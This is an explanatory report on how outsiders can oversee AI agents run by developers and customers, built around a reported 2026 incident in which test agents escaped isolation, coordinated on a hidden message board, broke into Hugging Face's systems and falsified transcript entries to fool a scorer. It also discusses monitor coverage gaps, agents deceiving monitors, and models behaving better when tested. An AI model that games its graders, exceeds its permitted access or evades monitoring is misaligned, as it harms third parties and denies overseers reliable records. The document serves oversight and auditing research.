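# Overseeing AI agents inside organisations the overseer does not control

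## Who oversees whom, and what does the overseer lack?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using accounts, with little step-by-step direction. Companies and government departments increasingly use such agents, and AI developers use them to build the next generation of models. Outsiders cannot see most of this work. Regulators, independent researchers and sometimes the firm that supplied the agents want to know what the agents do, and want someone to correct what goes wrong. They have to oversee the work indirectly, because another organisation controls the computers where it happens.

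The overseer, the host organisation and the agents form a chain of delegation. The overseer is any outside party that tries to learn what the agents do and to have problems corrected. It depends on the host, which controls the systems, records and staff around the agents and gives the agents their tasks. Many hosts run a monitor, a program (often itself an AI model) that reads agents' activity and flags what looks harmful. Staff read the flags and pass some of them to managers, who decide what to tell people outside. An agent can also hand part of its task to other agents. Anyone or anything through which the overseer sees or influences the agents is an intermediary, and every intermediary can lose or leave out some of what it passes on.

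What an overseer can do depends on access, leverage and accountability. Access means the systems, records and people the overseer may examine. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, says outside investigators of an agent incident would need, among other things, to run the models involved, read complete transcripts (the stored records of an agent's messages, reasoning and actions) and interview staff (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Leverage means the overseer's ability to get the host organisation to change what it does. For example, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends taking serious or unresolved concerns to the developer's board of directors, bypassing the staff who run the systems. Accountability determines who must explain or report to whom, and who bears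 the consequences. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most capable models must send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of those models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

An overseer can have leverage over a company without access to its agents, and vice versa. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The power to sue gives a state leverage even if it has never watched an agent at work. A researcher inside the company may watch agents all day but have no power to stop one.

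### Two settings

In one setting, the host is an AI developer and the agents are its own. Charnock and colleagues call a developer's use of AI models in its own research, development and operations "internal use". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) had earlier defined "internal deployment" more narrowly, as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. The broader definition suits oversight better because it includes models already on sale, which can also run inside the company with fewer safeguards than customers get.

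Internal use has grown quickly. Stix and colleagues reported in April 2025 that AI systems had generated more than a quarter of new code at Google. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put the figure for its own code at over 80%, as reported in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. The two companies probably count differently, so the figures don't form a trend line, but the direction is hard to doubt. Stix and colleagues acknowledged a "significant information gap" at the time about how companies use their systems internally, and found no public evidence either way on whether they did so with minimal scrutiny. They also read more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and concluded that most could, on some readings, already cover internal deployment. An authority may therefore be unable to apply an existing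 rule because it doesn't have the facts it needs.

In the other setting, an AI company supplies agents to a customer, and the customer is the host. The supplier knows the model and can build controls into the product. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an account of a break-in by its own agents, that its customers' products carry standing instructions to the model, surrounding software and a second model that reviews actions. But the customer decides which files and accounts the agents may use and keeps the records of how their work turned out, so each party lacks information that the other has.

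A testing contract produced something close to this split in 2026. Irregular, an outside evaluation firm, tested a model for OpenAI in an environment that should have been cut off from the internet but wasn't, and the model attacked a real website as though it were part of the exercise. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the case, adds that Irregular later traced several customers' disclosures to a single fault in one test scenario. Each customer knew about its own model and incident, but the common cause was in an environment that Irregular ran.

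### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of the safeguards its products carry so that the results would show the models' full ability. The most active was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently looking for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on a shared message board and about 700 in the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.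 OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

The usual form of outside testing could hardly have caught this. Charnock and colleagues write that most third-party evaluations have examined a model through an external interface before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version is too late, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluation organisation that wants to do the embedded work it recommends, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But it is plainly right about timing, because no release was planned for the model behind most of the attack.

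A bigger difficulty than timing is that the same model can behave very differently in different settings. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during evaluations of this kind. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. The figure is OpenAI's own, and the drop may not always be that large. But even a much smaller drop would mean that someone who tested the product learned little about how the same model behaves inside the company.

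Testing a model also doesn't show which of its activities the company is monitoring. Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors on many of its large training runs and on most of its internal use of coding agents, but none on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI made it by running monitors over past activity after improving them with hindsight.

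Tests before release still have some value here. Outside evaluators have occasionally tested internal models and versions without the usual refusals, and someone who had tested the research model that way might well have seen how far it would go to finish a task. But an outsider with access only to the model would not have known that OpenAI was launching tens of thousands of agents at once on a set of 898 tasks, including 198 that every model it had tried had failed.

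### Not knowing and not saying

If an overseer hears of no incidents, there may have been none, the host may not know what its agents did, or the host may know and not have told the overseer.

In the July incident, the host mainly lacked knowledge. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI worked out that the intruders were probably its own agents. Yet some people at OpenAI had known parts of what was happening for weeks. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June on-call staff traced an alert to the security tests and advised that the tests did not need to stop. Another alert followed on 5 July, and OpenAI repaired the damage and resumed testing two days later. The leaders responsible for that response did not know that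 the message board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some should have prompted an earlier response.

So treating "the host" as a single party is convenient but inaccurate. If an overseer had asked those leaders in the first week of July whether agents were communicating without permission, they would probably have given a sincere but wrong answer.

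Anthropic had a similar experience that summer, when it reviewed more than 141,000 past security tests and found three cases in which its models had reached real organisations' systems. SC Media reports that two of the affected organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. Before the review, an outsider could have asked Anthropic and both of those organisations about the incidents and learned nothing.

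A host may have respectable reasons for withholding what it knows. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Other reasons are less respectable. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a developer that has publicly vouched for its monitoring and does not want anyone to learn that the monitoring failed. Legal risk also discourages disclosure. They recall that a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that expects to surrender whatever it writes down has a reason to write less and perhaps to investigate less, which would leave the company itself knowing less.

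The published accounts do not show OpenAI concealing the break-in once it understood what had happened, and it told Hugging Face the same day. But outsiders must rely largely on OpenAI's own account for this. OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and their task did not include checking OpenAI's report.

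Suppose, to use invented figures, that a host notices 80% of its serious incidents and reports 90% of those. The overseer then hears of 72% (0.8 × 0.9), and the other 28% look exactly like good behaviour. The share would rise to 80% if the host reported everything it noticed, or to 90% if it noticed everything and still reported at the same rate. An overseer who works only from the host's records cannot tell whether detection or reporting is weaker, because a missing entry looks the same either way. The records that do exist may also be wrong in places, as Wijk and colleagues found with some of the transcripts they read. The two problems need different remedies, since a legal duty to report does not reveal incidents the host never noticed, and better monitors do not stop a manager from withholding the results.

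Evidence from outside the host can help with both. OpenAI made its connection on 20 July partly because Hugging Face had its own records. OpenAI's staff had just found stolen credentials, and Hugging Face had already replaced those same credentials after its breach. Few overseers can count on such evidence, because although agents leave traces at another company when they damage it, they may leave none outside their own employer when they quietly spoil its research.

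### Four arrangements

An external auditor is an independent body that checks whether stated claims are true or stated rules are followed, usually at set times and with most of the evidence supplied by the host. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires large developers of frontier models to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. The auditor therefore misses whatever the host has missed or left out, unless the audit includes its own search for evidence.

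An embedded evaluator belongs to an independent body but works inside the host, with access like that of the host's own staff. Anthropic began such an arrangement with METR in October 2026. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch. Anthropic says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. This helps when the host knows about a problem but does not disclose it. An evaluator who knew everything Anthropic knew would still have to look for incidents that nobody there had noticed. Charnock and colleagues expect on-site evaluators to be better at this too, since they can compare what the developer tells them with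 what they see in practice.

Anthropic likens its arrangement with METR to bank regulators' practice of stationing resident inspectors permanently in the largest banks. Both arrangements place outsiders on site, but bank examiners have a legal right to enter, while METR's researchers are there because Anthropic agreed to let them in. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes embedded evaluation generally as voluntary, with the companies keeping considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

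The supplier's on-site staff, who belong to the customer setting, are engineers or advisers whom an AI supplier places at a customer to set up and watch its agents. They are likely to know the agents better than an auditor would, and they may see permissions and working habits that the supplier could not see from its own offices. They are also the only ones of the four with no claim to independence, since they are checking their employer's product at a client their employer wants to keep.

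## How much of what the agents do reaches an outsider?

In all four arrangements, the overseer starts mostly with records the host keeps. Suppose an agent at an AI company copies a password it has no permission to use. An outsider will normally learn of this only if the company's software records the action, a monitor covers that part of the agent's work and flags the action, a person reviews the flag in time to act, and someone tells the outsider. The host controls all of these steps, though usually through different people. Engineers set up the recording, a safety or security team runs the monitors and reads the flags, and managers and lawyers decide what information leaves the company.

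### From the action to the outside reader

Recording can fail for ordinary reasons. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the transcripts OpenAI gave them lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Restarts of the agents' working environments had erased some recent history, and some transcripts stopped early. They estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the shared message board between 7 and 13 July. Charnock and colleagues describe this as about 10% of agent activity being missing, but the estimate covers only the message board. The share missing from the rest of the agents' work could be larger or smaller.

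A complete record helps only if something reads it. The most capable monitors are too expensive to run on everything, so developers often use cheap monitors for most activity and keep the stronger ones for work they consider risky. A mistake in the rules that sort the work can send dangerous activity to a weak monitor or to none. During a three-week trial assessment at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found that the company's monitoring missed some kinds of agent activity altogether.

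The best-known coverage figure comes from OpenAI, which reported in spring 2026 that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside its monitoring, mainly in what IT Brief UK calls bespoke or local setups. The figure referred only to internal coding agents, so it could be accurate even though OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on the July security tests. Those monitors read what agents write while working out what to do. If coding made up half of a company's agent activity (an invented share), monitoring 99.9% of the coding alone would leave about half of all agent activity unmonitored. OpenAI says it now aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools.

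A monitor may also read a harmful action and fail to flag it. Charnock and colleagues collect several published detection rates, which measure rather different things:

- Anthropic tested the monitors it uses during training on known reward hacks, which are ways of earning credit for a task without doing it as intended. The monitors reliably detected around 90%. In a much harsher test, which Anthropic considers unrealistic, about 40% of the hacks ended up below the threshold for severity.
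- Anthropic has separately reported catch rates above 80%.
- OpenAI has reported that its monitors do better than its employees at raising concerns.

A monitor's detection rate for known hacks shows how well it finds what its designers already know to look for. A monitor that catches more than employees do may still miss a lot if employees see little of what the agents do. None of these figures gives the share of all harmful actions that a company's monitors catch, which nobody can calculate directly without knowing how many they missed. METR's trial at Anthropic also found that fairly basic attempts to deceive the monitors worked reliably.

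Monitors do better when they can read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that this raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. OpenAI researchers reach the same broad conclusion in *Monitoring Monitorability*, but warn that the advantage may be fragile because different training methods or larger models could make the reasoning less revealing. There is already some sign of this in OpenAI's newer model Astra, which is better at controlling its written reasoning than GPT-5.6, one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident. A detection rate therefore applies only to the monitor and model tested, and can go out of date when either changes.

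People then have to review what the monitor flags. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) summarises OpenAI's figures for its first five months of monitoring coding agents. The system analysed tens of millions of agent runs and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts for human review, many of them from deliberate tests. It raised none at the highest severity. That workload is manageable, but a low count of alerts, like an absence of reported incidents, could also mean that the monitor misses most misconduct.

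Keeping the workload that low requires a very accurate monitor. Suppose that one run in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 80% of harmful runs but also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In ten million runs it would raise 800 genuine flags and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 7% of the runs reviewers read would be harmful. A stricter filter would reduce the false flags but also discard some of the 800 genuine ones. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the later stages of its own review process, and that it sometimes updates filters without checking how many genuine cases they lose.

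Review also has to be quick. By OpenAI's timeline, less than twelve hours passed on 11 July between the first leak of internal data from Hugging Face's servers and the first time agents ran commands there. A reviewer who checked the flags once a day could easily have missed that interval. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor raising a concern. It expects the staff on call for serious alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

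But fast review does little good if the reviewer draws the wrong conclusion. Staff linked the alert of 27 June to agents using an improvised message board, but still let the tests continue. Judged only by response time, the handling of that alert would probably count as a success.

Even a correct finding may not reach anyone outside the company. Charnock and colleagues write that developers do not currently disclose what fraction of their internal agent activity they monitor, and OpenAI's figure for coding is at best a partial exception. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident learned much more than most outsiders do, but OpenAI had the right to have specified information removed from their report before publication. The version they gave the company privately contained more than 100 extracts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30, and they paraphrased some of the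 others. They state that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. In 2025, Stix and colleagues proposed that companies share safety information about internal systems with selected government agencies without making all of it public.

### Multiplying the steps

In an invented but plausible example, monitors cover 95% of harmful actions and flag 80% of those they cover, and staff review 90% of the flags in time. If the steps are independent, staff review 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.684, or about 68%, of harmful actions in time. The other 32% consists of 5 percentage points that no monitor covered, 19 that monitors covered but did not flag, and nearly 8 that monitors flagged but staff did not review in time.

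Most of the loss here is in detection. Raising detection to 95% would bring the total to 81%, while perfect coverage would bring it only to 72%. If the records also held only 90% of actions, and the host disclosed 90% of what it reviewed, an outsider would hear of about 55%.

Multiplying these rates is safe when each one is measured on the harmful actions that got through the previous step, but published rates rarely are. A company can measure coverage over all its traffic, detection on a set of test cases, and review times over all its flags, which are three different populations. Multiplying the results assumes that harmful actions are as likely to be covered as harmless ones, and as easy to spot as the test cases.

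Monitors may well cover less of the harmful activity than of activity overall, because unusual work is likely to lack monitoring and may also be where agents misbehave most. The July security tests are an example of both. If monitors cover 95% of all activity but only 60% of harmful activity, the share of harmful activity that reaches an outsider is 43% rather than 68%. An agent that tries to hide what it is doing can reduce both coverage and detection. But a flagrant act is easier to flag and more likely to get someone's attention quickly, so the worst actions may be more likely than average to reach an outsider.

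The independence assumption matters even more when many agents are involved. If ten agents misbehaved and each had an independent 68% chance of timely review, all ten would escape it only about once in 100,000 times. This calculation would be badly wrong for hundreds of agents in a single unmonitored test, because one gap in monitoring hides all of them.

An outsider with enough access can avoid the assumption by testing the whole chain at once. Charnock and colleagues suggest running agent activity through the live monitoring system to see whether it gets detected. An evaluator could go further by planting 100 harmless imitations of misconduct and counting how many reach a reviewer in time. If 68 did, the estimated rate for such cases would be 68%, give or take about nine percentage points. The result would hold only for misconduct that resembles the imitations, and only if the reviewers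 did not know about the test.

### What a sample can show

An outsider who doesn't trust the host's flags can read transcripts directly, though hardly ever all of them. Say that a share *f* of transcripts shows harm and the outsider draws *n* at random from a large collection. Each one has a chance of 1 − *f* of being harmless, so the chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − *f*)^*n*, and the chance of finding at least one harmful case is

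1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If one transcript in 10,000 shows harm, a random sample of 1,300, about as many as Wijk and colleagues had, has only a 12% chance of including one that does. An outsider needs about 30,000 transcripts for a 95% chance.

| Share of transcripts showing harm | Chance that 1,300 random transcripts include a case | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | about 300 |
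| 1 in 1,000 | 73% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.3% | about 300,000 |

Finding no harmful transcripts in a sample doesn't rule out many harmful ones among the rest. Someone who reads 1,300 random transcripts and finds no harm can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 430 of all the transcripts is harmful. If the company has ten million transcripts, up to about 23,000 could still be harmful.

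The formula also holds only if readers recognise harm whenever they see it. If they recognise it 80% of the time, they need more than 37,000 transcripts instead of 30,000. Recognising harm is difficult with agents because their transcripts can be very long. Many of those from the July incident ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, and they sometimes took a while to catch those agents' errors.

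The outsider also has to sample at random from all the transcripts. An outsider who instead picks four weeks of the year at random and reads every transcript from them will miss a one-week incident more than nine times in ten.

Targeted samples work much better than random ones when the overseer knows what to look for. Most of the investigators' 1,300 transcripts came from a search that OpenAI ran for transcripts mentioning the message board, in tests that had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. In a collection with that rate, an outsider needs to draw only 42 transcripts at random for a 95% chance of finding a case.

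An outsider can also decide where to look without knowing a search term. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved. An outsider who expected agents to cheat when they got stuck could have started with the unsolved tasks.

But a targeted sample does not show how common a problem is elsewhere. To estimate that, an outsider needs a random sample as well. The 7% describes agents that had mostly found the message board, where other agents were sharing ways to falsify records, and there is no reason to expect the same rate among OpenAI's agents generally. It is also the share of transcripts with at least one false entry, and the share of individual actions was presumably far smaller. Nor can a targeted sample prove that harm is absent, because the search finds only what matches its terms. This search could have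 missed agents that used another channel and never mentioned the board. The investigators had to rely on OpenAI to run it. They could request more data, and received it, but could not search the company's systems themselves.

### When the records are incomplete or false

All of these calculations depend on the transcripts being accurate. At least 96 transcripts from the July incident contained falsified entries, in which the recorded command or its output differed from the real one. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, all of these were small and obvious trials, and the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer rather than human readers. The true number is probably higher, because the investigators found several cases that their automated search had missed. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but acknowledge that they could have missed it.

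OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues, however, found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors read a different log from the one the investigators received, but then an outsider would want to know why the investigators did not get the more reliable log. The published accounts do not resolve this, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

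The agents did little to disguise their reasoning, so a reader could sometimes find a false entry in a transcript next to the agent's explanation of it. This was lucky, and overseers can't count on it with models that have more control over what they write.

A better remedy for a doubtful record is to check it against one kept by a different system. Wijk and colleagues estimated the completeness of the transcripts this way. They drew 100 messages at random from a copy of the message board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. The messages were in a store for software packages, while the transcripts came from the system that ran the agents, so a gap in one did not necessarily mean a gap in the other. A sample of 100 gives a margin of error of roughly six percentage points either way. The method can test only for actions that leave a trace in the second system,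 so it could not show whether the transcripts had left out actions that never touched the message board.

Records at another organisation are more valuable, since the host can't edit them. Hugging Face's investigation had found the stolen credentials, the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI's agents had used. Within the host, ordinary security logs can serve a similar purpose. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came from a general cybersecurity tool. An overseer could also compare the computing time a company has used with the amount its transcripts account for. This won't work everywhere, because developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing, according to a METR finding cited by Charnock and colleagues.

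Two logs are independent only as long as nobody can change both. OpenAI made its copy of the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents altered the copy in any way that mattered, but they could not rule it out. A host could remove much of this doubt by sending its records straight to storage that neither the agents nor the staff who run them can alter. An outsider would still have to check that the host sends all its records there.

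The overseer will miss some harm however carefully it compares logs. An action may leave no trace in any log, or every log may record it correctly without anyone recognising it as harmful. If an agent deliberately writes slightly worse code than it could, or leaves one relevant result out of a summary, even a complete and accurate transcript can look like ordinary work. An outsider might have to redo the task to notice.

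## What can an external audit establish?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an external auditor's job as verifying AI developers' safety and security claims, and judging their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. According to the paper, nobody was yet doing this in full at the end of 2025. Some of the 48 authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, such as METR and Apollo Research, so the proposal partly describes work they would like to do.

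### From criteria to opinion

Suppose a company announces, much as OpenAI did in spring 2026, that its monitors read 99.9% of what its coding agents do, and then hires an auditor to check the figure.

The auditor first needs criteria that specify whether 99.9% is a share of messages, agent runs or computing time, which months it covers, and whether a monitor has "read" a run if it saw only a summary. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to fix their criteria in advance, but acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set exists for frontier AI. Until one does, auditors and companies will have to settle definitions case by case, and a company will prefer definitions that make its results look better.

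The scope determines which systems the auditor examines. An auditor who looked only at coding agents could confirm the figure without learning about the security tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A good audit report therefore lists what the auditor left out and why, including anything the company refused to show.

The auditor would next ask for a list of every system that runs agents, the monitor's log, and a record of the agents' computing use, preferably one that a different team keeps. Staff interviews help show whether the list is complete.

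To test whether all runs were monitored, the auditor has to pick runs from the computing records and look for each one in the monitor's log. If the auditor picks runs from the monitor's log instead, every run will pass, because runs that no monitor covered never entered that log.

The auditor then drafts the findings and shows them to the company, which can correct factual errors or supply missing evidence. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to document the company's objections, so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. They also expect companies to get a chance to fix problems before publication. Such fixes are good for safety, but they mean the published findings will tend to look better than the auditor's initial findings.

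Finally, the auditor gives an opinion and says how firm it is. Auditors in other industries distinguish "limited" assurance, which means roughly that modest checks found nothing wrong, from "reasonable" assurance, which states that the claim holds and is based on more extensive checks. Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if the company withholds the computing records without a good reason. Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence on an important point must qualify their opinion or decline to give one.

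### Model, claim or company

An auditor can examine a model, a claim about safety, or a company's practices, and a good result for one is weak evidence about the others. In the July incident, tests of OpenAI's research model might have shown how far it would go to finish a task. An audit of the claim about monitoring coverage might have confirmed that monitors read nearly all coding work. But the auditor would have had to examine the company's practices to find out which other agents had no monitor and what staff did with the alert of 27 June.

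Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole company from one part of it. An auditor may examine a well-behaved public product while a research model with wider permissions runs elsewhere in the company. A small change to a filter or a tool can also make last month's tests irrelevant. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination, and strong protection around a product does not help if someone can steal the model from a poorly guarded research system. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the company as the main unit of analysis.

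The paper is much less useful on AI customers, because it deliberately leaves out companies that only use systems others have built. It adds that an audit of such a customer would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model or system. A clean audit of the supplier is not enough either, because it does not show whether a particular customer has given its agents access to the payroll.

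### How far inside the auditor can see

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that AI developers can sign, calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but does not define the term precisely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to define it in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They divide access into access to the model, information about it, and time to work on it.

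An outsider with no special access can only use the released product, with its usage limits and safeguards in the way. Above this, the paper proposes three levels, each of which includes the one before:

| Access level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it before release, read its reasoning, switch off safety filters, try versions without the usual refusals | Sensitive topics in the training data, standing instructions, a list of safeguards and how well they perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
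| AL2 | Train it further on their own data, see the probabilities behind its choice of words and how the filters respond | Settings for tools and data connections, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Inspect and alter its internal calculations, examine the filters directly | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, rules on which employees can use what | More than 20 working days |

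The authors read the Code's "best practice" as AL1, "the state of the art" as AL2 and "more innovative" methods as AL3, but they accept that others could interpret it differently. They think companies could offer AL2 now without serious security risk. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried evaluating a closed model with full internal access.

Actual access has sometimes fallen short even of AL1. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model, OpenAI told METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is useful, but the evaluator must rely on the company's word.

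More of one kind of access may not make up for a lack of another. If someone has planted a backdoor in a model (behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger), an evaluator who can only query the model may never find the trigger, even with the full training data. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues also point out that detailed documents are little use to an evaluator who has no time to read them.

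These levels suit tests of a model's dangerous abilities better than oversight of agents at work. None of them lists transcripts of agents doing the company's own work, so an evaluator with complete AL3 access might still not know what the model did inside the company last week.

### What deeper access is worth

Companies resist giving auditors deeper access partly because it can expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an auditor gains from deeper access. They trained a small neural network to do an auditor's job and varied its size, how much access it had to the audited model, and how many queries or replies it was trained on. They could then compare combinations that performed equally well to estimate how much extra data or computing power would replace a given amount of access.

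One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. The researchers used 1,650 small models of their own for this. The gap in treatment can range from 0 to 1. A larger probe cut the average error in estimating it by 0.02 to 0.10, while deeper access cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries also helped a good deal. It makes sense that deeper access added little, because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which anyone who can query the model can already see.

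Access mattered far more when the developer was cheating. In this task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored the probe by the chance that it rated a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power it had. On average, adding the number behind each answer raised the score by 0.08, adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by a further 0.05.

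The third task is the closest to current AI systems. The probe had to spot lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one internal layer added 0.13 to the score on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe trained on 3,000 examples without any internal layers scored 0.90, compared with 0.92 for a probe with one layer and 100 examples. With one layer and 3,000 examples, the score reached 0.98.

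These scores fell sharply when the models lied in ways the probes had not been trained to detect. Probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new types, and more access or more data made them worse on some new types. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of deception to look for, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to a real audit.

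Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules on audits should specify access, data and computing power together, according to what the audit is for. Their numbers come from three tasks, none of which involved agents or the records agents leave, and they do not claim that the same trade-offs hold elsewhere. But the cheating result probably matters for oversight in general, since it shows that an auditor who receives only final answers may be unable to tell whether they are genuine, even with unlimited time.

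### How sure the auditor can be

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit should give. Despite the similar names, these do not correspond to the access levels above. For instance, even an AAL-1 audit can include the raw scores behind a model's choice of words, which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues place above basic query access.

| Assurance level | Time and main evidence | What the auditor might conclude | What could still escape the auditor |
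|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, with company statements taken largely on trust | Three weeks of tests gave no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Practice that differs from the documents, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal logs, decision records and staff interviews | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample, long-running concealment |
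| AAL-3, high | Years; access to all models, relevant staff and safety-related messages, with continuous monitoring | The company has done no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

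The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be practicable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if heavy investment began soon.

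An AAL-2 audit of OpenAI in June 2026 would have had a fair chance of finding the unmonitored security tests if the auditor had sampled them, and little chance otherwise. An AAL-3 auditor would have had authority to look at everything, but an auditor with years of continuous access to staff and systems is hard to distinguish from an embedded evaluator. Only the two lower levels are audits in the usual sense, and at those levels the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

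### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published reviews of three risk reports in which Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low. METR audited that claim by reading Anthropic's argument, looking at some of the unpublished evidence and saying how far it agreed. Brundage and colleagues count the earliest review among the first AAL-1 audits.

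METR's (2025) review concerned sabotage, the risk that a model's misaligned actions help cause a catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds.

In 2026 Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and a 3 March revision separately, and recommends the first review because it covers the report as METR originally received it. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its main disagreement was about how well Anthropic's tests would detect bad behaviour, since the model might recognise a test and behave better in it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

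METR disagreed more strongly with Anthropic's report on automated research. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of its tests of the model's ability to work alone had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

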